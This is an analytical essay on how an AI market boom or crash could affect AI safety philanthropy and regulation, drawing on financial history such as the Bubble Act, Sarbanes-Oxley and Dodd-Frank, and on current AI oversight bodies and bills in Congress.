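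When the pause ended, Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for grants. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, it estimated that only 40% to 70% of its grants from the previous 18 months would have met that standard. It still expected its spending on longtermist causes to stay level or rise. Its total grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, kept giving through the downturn but could not replace everything FTX had promised.

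An AI crash would differ from FTX's collapse in that organisations would lose future gifts but keep past ones. FTX's donations were recoverable because they came from a fraudulent company. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming donations from Anthropic employees, told Transformer that gifts from their legitimately earned shares would not face the same demands for repayment. However, an AI crash could hit most of the field's donors at once. Even in 2022, when those donors held different assets (cryptocurrency and Meta shares), both fell.

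### Should donors hold AI shares?

The best argument for holding AI shares is mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, safety work becomes more urgent and AI shares may rise, so a donor who owns them could have more money when it is most useful.

Suppose a donor has $100 million, and there is a 40% chance that AI advances quickly, in which case each dollar does twice as much good. An index fund will be worth $100 million either way. AI shares will be worth $175 million if AI advances quickly and $50 million if it doesn't, which also averages $100 million. On average, the index fund does 0.4 × 100 × 2 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 units of good, and the AI shares do 0.4 × 175 × 2 + 0.6 × 50 = 170.

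The argument depends on share prices following the technology, and they may not. Suppose that in half the cases where AI advances quickly, competition leaves the companies with little profit and their shares fall to $50 million anyway. The AI shares then produce 0.2 × 175 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 × 2 + 0.6 × 50 = 120 units, less than the index fund. If AI shares are overpriced, a donor could run out of money while the danger is still growing.

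The example also assumes that a second $50 million does as much good as the first. An organisation that has to close loses its staff and their experience, so losing $50 million may do more harm than gaining $75 million does good. This favours a more diversified portfolio.

Critics object that donors with AI shares would lose money from policies they might otherwise support, such as a pause in development. Putting the shares in a charity reduces the chance of personal gain. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 for this reason, according to Pollard. But the charity would still have more to give if the labs did well, so its staff could be reluctant to fund the labs' strongest critics. Selling the shares would remove that conflict, but it can mean giving up a very large gain. The FTX estate sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024, when the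 company was worth about $18 billion. Anthropic is now worth nearly 80 times as much, though new shares have diluted the old ones.

Donors can protect their grants by selling some of their shares before a crash. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of AI shares and gives away $100 million a year. If the shares halve in value, it must sell 20% of them to fund a year's grants instead of 10%, and it will own far fewer when prices recover. If it had sold $300 million of shares beforehand and kept the cash, it could pay three years of grants without selling any shares at the low price. Its grantees could protect themselves further by asking for money in advance, since many of the Future Fund's broken promises were instalments that were not yet due.

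## Does a boom or a crash help governments to regulate AI?

A boom gives AI companies money to spend on politics and makes governments reluctant to slow an industry their economies rely on, though it also makes voters and legislators pay attention to AI. Crashes have often led to new laws, but most of those laws have protected investors and depositors. A crash in AI shares would therefore be more likely to change accounting rules than the rules on testing dangerous models.

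### Loose rules in booms, strict rules after crashes

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) found a similar political pattern in ten of the most spectacular financial booms and crashes since 1720. During most of the booms, governments loosened the rules or enforced them less strictly, and often subsidised lending as well. After the crash, those in power lost office in all but one case, and their successors usually brought in stricter rules and new agencies, which did not always survive the next boom. Sweden in the 1990s fits the pattern least. It freed its banks from old restrictions but kept supervising them properly, which Dagher attributes to strong institutions and little corruption.

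The budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, changed with the cycle too. It grew steadily from 1985 to 1995, stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom, and rose steeply after the crash.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the legal scholar John Coffee attributes the cycle to investors being less organised than financial companies. Investors are numerous and scattered, while the companies are few and rich, so the companies normally win. After a crisis, ambitious politicians temporarily find it worthwhile to organise investors. When calm returns, regulators write weaker rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and legislators repeal some of them. Coffee thinks limits on system-wide risk are the most likely to be weakened, because even investors' usual representatives may oppose them if they reduce lending and jobs. AI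 safety has a similar problem, since the people it protects are even more scattered than investors.

Voters may also encourage the cycle. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation as a signal to voters, and rules end up looser in booms than they should be.

Dagher chose famous crashes, so the ten cases don't show how often governments loosen rules in booms that end without a crash. The evidence that governments tighten rules after a crash is broader. *Financial Crises and Liberalization* (2019) covers 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 and finds that crises led governments to reverse earlier deregulation. For the United States, *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) finds a strong link between crises and major securities laws but a much weaker one for banking laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial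 Legislation* (2021) traces seven major American laws to various triggers, including close elections and a bank merger, so a government can pass a major law without waiting for a crash.

### The Bubble Act, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Some critics think legislators should not act straight after a crash, because public anger pushes them to pass something before anyone understands what went wrong. Ribstein's *Bubble Laws* (2003) helped to establish this view. The evidence from three well-known laws is mixed.

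Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, before the South Sea Company's shares crashed. The company, which mainly exchanged its own shares for government debt, had bribed politicians, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. The price rose from £120 in January to about £550 in early June. The Act barred new companies from selling shares without Parliament's approval and stopped existing ones from working outside their charters. The South Sea Company had pushed for the law because other new companies were competing for investors' money. When the government prosecuted three of them, the market panicked, and South Sea shares fell too.

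Parliament kept the act after the crash and later restricted short selling. It repealed the act in June 1825, during the next great boom, when members of Parliament sat on the boards of many new companies. A panic followed that autumn, and nearly a tenth of English banks had failed by the end of 1826. The repeal fits the theory well, but the act's passage does not, because a dominant company wanted strict rules during a boom to hurt its rivals. Critics suspect a similar motive when a leading AI lab asks for regulation.

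Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 American law on company accounts, fits Ribstein's criticism best. After the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 following an accounting fraud, the House of Representatives passed a bill with one day of debate. By April the Senate had lost its sense of urgency. The telecoms company WorldCom revealed its own fraud on 26 June, and the bill became law about five weeks later. It required independent directors on the committees that oversee audits, banned most company loans to executives, made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

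Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that much of this consisted of old proposals. Less than two years earlier, a former SEC chairman had tried to restrict auditors' other services, and Congress had blocked him. Of 25 studies on the question, 19 suggested that the ban was unnecessary. Those studies are better evidence about the ordinary quality of audits than about whether a rule prevents a rare, enormous fraud, but they do suggest that Congress paid little attention to evidence.

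Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. The act created a consumer protection agency for financial products, required banks to hold more capital against losses, and set up a procedure for closing large financial companies. It also left 390 rules for regulators to write. By the end of 2015 they had finished 267 and had not yet proposed 83.

By then the next boom was under way. A 2018 ProMarket article describes the Senate voting to relax the rules for small and mid-sized banks after a year of record share prices. Under the resulting law, some strict oversight no longer applied automatically to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023.

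Ribstein's remedy was to make such laws expire unless legislators renew them. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes a passage praising the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001, for forcing Congress to reconsider some of the law's powers in a calmer atmosphere. Coffee thinks legislators soon remove the flaws anyway, and sees a bigger danger that they will weaken the useful parts too. An expiry date could be risky for an AI law because it might come up for renewal during a boom, when the companies it restrained would be most influential.

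### The bodies that oversee AI

Governance capacity means the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and political room a government has to oversee AI. The three main Western bodies have very different mixes of these.

| Body | Money and staff | Powers and position |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests leading models before release; part of the government's science department |
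| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Part of a standards agency; no permanent director |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

Britain is spending more on AI safety during the boom, unlike the SEC in the 1990s. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute will get an extra £120 million ($161 million), alongside £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the same package as a way to expand British AI companies, so the government is promoting the industry while paying for safety tests.

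The American centre has become weaker. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that its director resigned in July after three months and that the head of its parent agency took over temporarily. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described the centre as "tiny" and reported that it had stopped publishing its research and that its staff report to the White House. This reporting line raises doubts about the centre's independence, since a president may not want bad news about an industry that supports the stock market. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding.

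By contrast, the British AI Security Institute still publishes results. In one set of its tests, recent Chinese models with downloadable weights were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

All three bodies are small compared with the labs. The institute's extra $161 million would have paid for about three days of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026, although testing a model costs far less than building one. The institute also pays much less. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, while the institute's highest advertised pay package that year was £145,000 (about $195,000). Some people will accept lower pay to work in public service, but an institute that trains good evaluators will probably lose many of them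 to the labs.

A regulator's spending is also a poor guide to how strict it is. Dagher found that spending on staff at Ireland's central bank rose throughout the boom before 2008, while the government openly promised light-touch regulation. The EU AI Office has a stronger tool in its power to impose fines. A 3% fine would currently cost Anthropic about $2 billion. But a fine comes only after a breach, and the office still needs experts who can prove that a breach occurred. Some of its staff promote European AI instead of enforcing the law.

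### Lobbying money and dependence on AI

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. During the housing boom, mortgage bankers and brokers put nearly $847,000 into President Bush's 2004 campaign, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because court rulings have since removed limits on independent spending. The $125 million is less than 0.02% of what the four largest builders of data centres plan to spend in 2026, so the industry could easily afford more.

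AI companies disagree about regulation, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Economic dependence on AI spending may matter more than donations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* cites Deutsche Bank's September 2025 warning that the United States might already have been in recession without AI spending. The warning probably overstates the dependence, because much of the money buys imported chips, which add little to American output. But a politician who supports strict rules still has to consider the market's reaction, such as the Nasdaq's fall after the midterm elections. The panic of 1720 shows that enforcing rules during a boom can help to end it.

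AI companies also depend on governments. Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that they need the government's help with building permits, electricity and copyright, and that governments are among their important customers. A government could ask for safety testing in return.

So far the boom has produced both looser and stricter rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had required labs to report safety tests to the government. Yet the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The theory of regulatory cycles fits AI poorly partly because banks entered their booms with decades of rules that governments could relax, whereas AI started with almost none.

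### The bills in Congress

Hürriyet Daily News links much of the pressure for new rules to security incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

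| Proposal | Main features | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | New regulator with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator needs enough experts to judge each model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for harm their models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
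| Anthropic's draft | Government can block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Evaluators need no licence; overrides some state laws |

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. After Politico published Anthropic's draft, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The South Sea Company wanted the Bubble Act to shut out rivals, but safety advocates complain that Anthropic's rules would restrain hardly anyone.

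Timing is a serious obstacle for all of them. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the new Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act by mid-2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028. The delays after Dodd-Frank suggest that the detailed rules could come even later. By then, the boom may well be over and the political mood could be different.

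### A short window for strict rules?

Some campaigners see a crash as their best chance to win limits on computing power, protection for workers and legal liability for AI products. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion, predicts that labs short of money would struggle to resist restrictions and that journalists and the public would turn against them. The post recommends building a broad movement outside the AI safety community, because people who had spent years warning about powerful AI would lose their audience after a crash.

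Readers objected in the comments that larger companies might buy the failing labs, that people would keep using AI, and that the investors who lost money would mostly accept the loss as a bad bet.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports the campaigners' case. Congress passed a rule it had recently blocked, because supporters had the proposal ready when WorldCom collapsed. But such opportunities can be brief, as the anger over Enron had faded within about six months.

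A crash might not weaken all the labs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably have enough money to keep lobbying through it, though OpenAI might not. The public response would also depend on who lost money. Using World Bank surveys from 2001 to 2011, Dagher found that governments tightened bank rules more when a crisis had cost taxpayers more. If AI shares fell by half and taxpayers lost nothing directly, the demand for new laws might be modest.

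### Lost credibility and smaller budgets

Leicht expects a crash to set back AI safety policy, contrary to what the campaigners hope. Experts on advanced AI have won attention by predicting faster progress than most people expected, and many policymakers would see a crash as proof that those experts were wrong. Policies against catastrophic risks would suffer most, because support for them depends on the belief that AI will become very powerful. Leicht thinks AI progress would continue anyway, and that populist politicians would push cruder measures instead. In this view, advocates should keep quiet for a while and return when interest recovers.

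Financial history shows why this worry is reasonable. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who ran the American agency that regulates futures trading, warned that certain financial contracts lacked oversight. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of those contracts from regulation. The 2008 crisis made her look right, and even Alan Greenspan, one of her opponents, changed his mind. An AI crash would instead make people who warn about AI look wrong, even though share prices are weak evidence of what models can do. However, their position is stronger than when Leicht wrote, because they can now point to actual incidents as well as forecasts.

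A crash could raise or lower government spending on AI oversight. Spending on financial regulators rose quickly after 2008, but they oversaw the industry that had caused the crisis. Britain cut most departments' budgets from 2010 to reduce its deficit. The AI Security Institute is part of an ordinary department, so a downturn could easily put its funding at risk unless ministers blamed AI for the recession. The American centre has a smaller budget, but also fewer political supporters.

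### Rescues and China

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably pump money into the financial system after an AI crash. He thinks this would mainly benefit the rich and might produce true populist movements. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. But the government had bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel three months earlier, so it would plausibly rescue an AI company it considered strategically important.

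Rescuing an AI lab would give a government leverage, because it could demand outside testing in exchange for its money. It would also give the government a reason to go easy on the lab afterwards. In Spain, regional governments controlled savings banks called *cajas*, and politicians ran many of them. Dagher describes how these banks financed the housing boom while the authorities did little to restrain them. A government that owned a fifth of a lab would lose money whenever its regulator delayed a model. Separating the agency that holds the shares from the one that tests the models would reduce this conflict, unless both answered to the same minister.

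Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) forecasts that a crash would help China. American companies would raise prices and turn to military contracts, while cheap Chinese models spread through the rest of the world. International rules would then become harder to agree on. Part of this forecast relied on the claim that language models were plateauing, which progress in 2026 has contradicted. The rest is more plausible, since Chinese models are only months behind and China's government pays for some of its AI development.

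Such a shift would probably make American regulation harder, because companies could argue that any new rule would give China the lead. Regulators faced similar pressure during an earlier boom. In the mid-2000s the SEC let large investment banks join a voluntary programme that helped them avoid tougher European supervision and allowed them to borrow more, and it ended the programme in 2008. This forecast is the hardest to test, because in none of the historical cases did a crash leave a rival country ahead in a dangerous technology.

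### Investor losses and AI safety

The laws that follow a financial crash tend to deal with how people lost their money. After the crash of 1825, Parliament tried to make banks safer by loosening a restriction, so that banks outside London could raise capital from more partners. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with false accounts, and Dodd-Frank with banks and mortgages. The dot-com crash led to no comparable law on internet privacy or security.

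After an AI crash, Congress would probably look at suppliers that fund their own customers, how long companies assume their chips will last, and off-balance-sheet commitments. Better rules on these would help outsiders see when a lab was under financial pressure, but they would not require anyone to test a model. A safety measure could still pass as part of a larger bill, as the rule on auditors did, but its supporters would have to persuade legislators whose voters were angry about their pensions.

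Accidents can produce safety rules more directly. In June 1889 part of a passenger train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another train, killing 80 people. Within three months Parliament had made better brakes and signalling compulsory on passenger railways. Government inspectors had recommended these measures for years, but many companies had resisted the cost. If Congress rejects the American AI bills now, they could still be used in the same way after a serious accident, although a bill written in advance may not cover the kind of accident that occurs.
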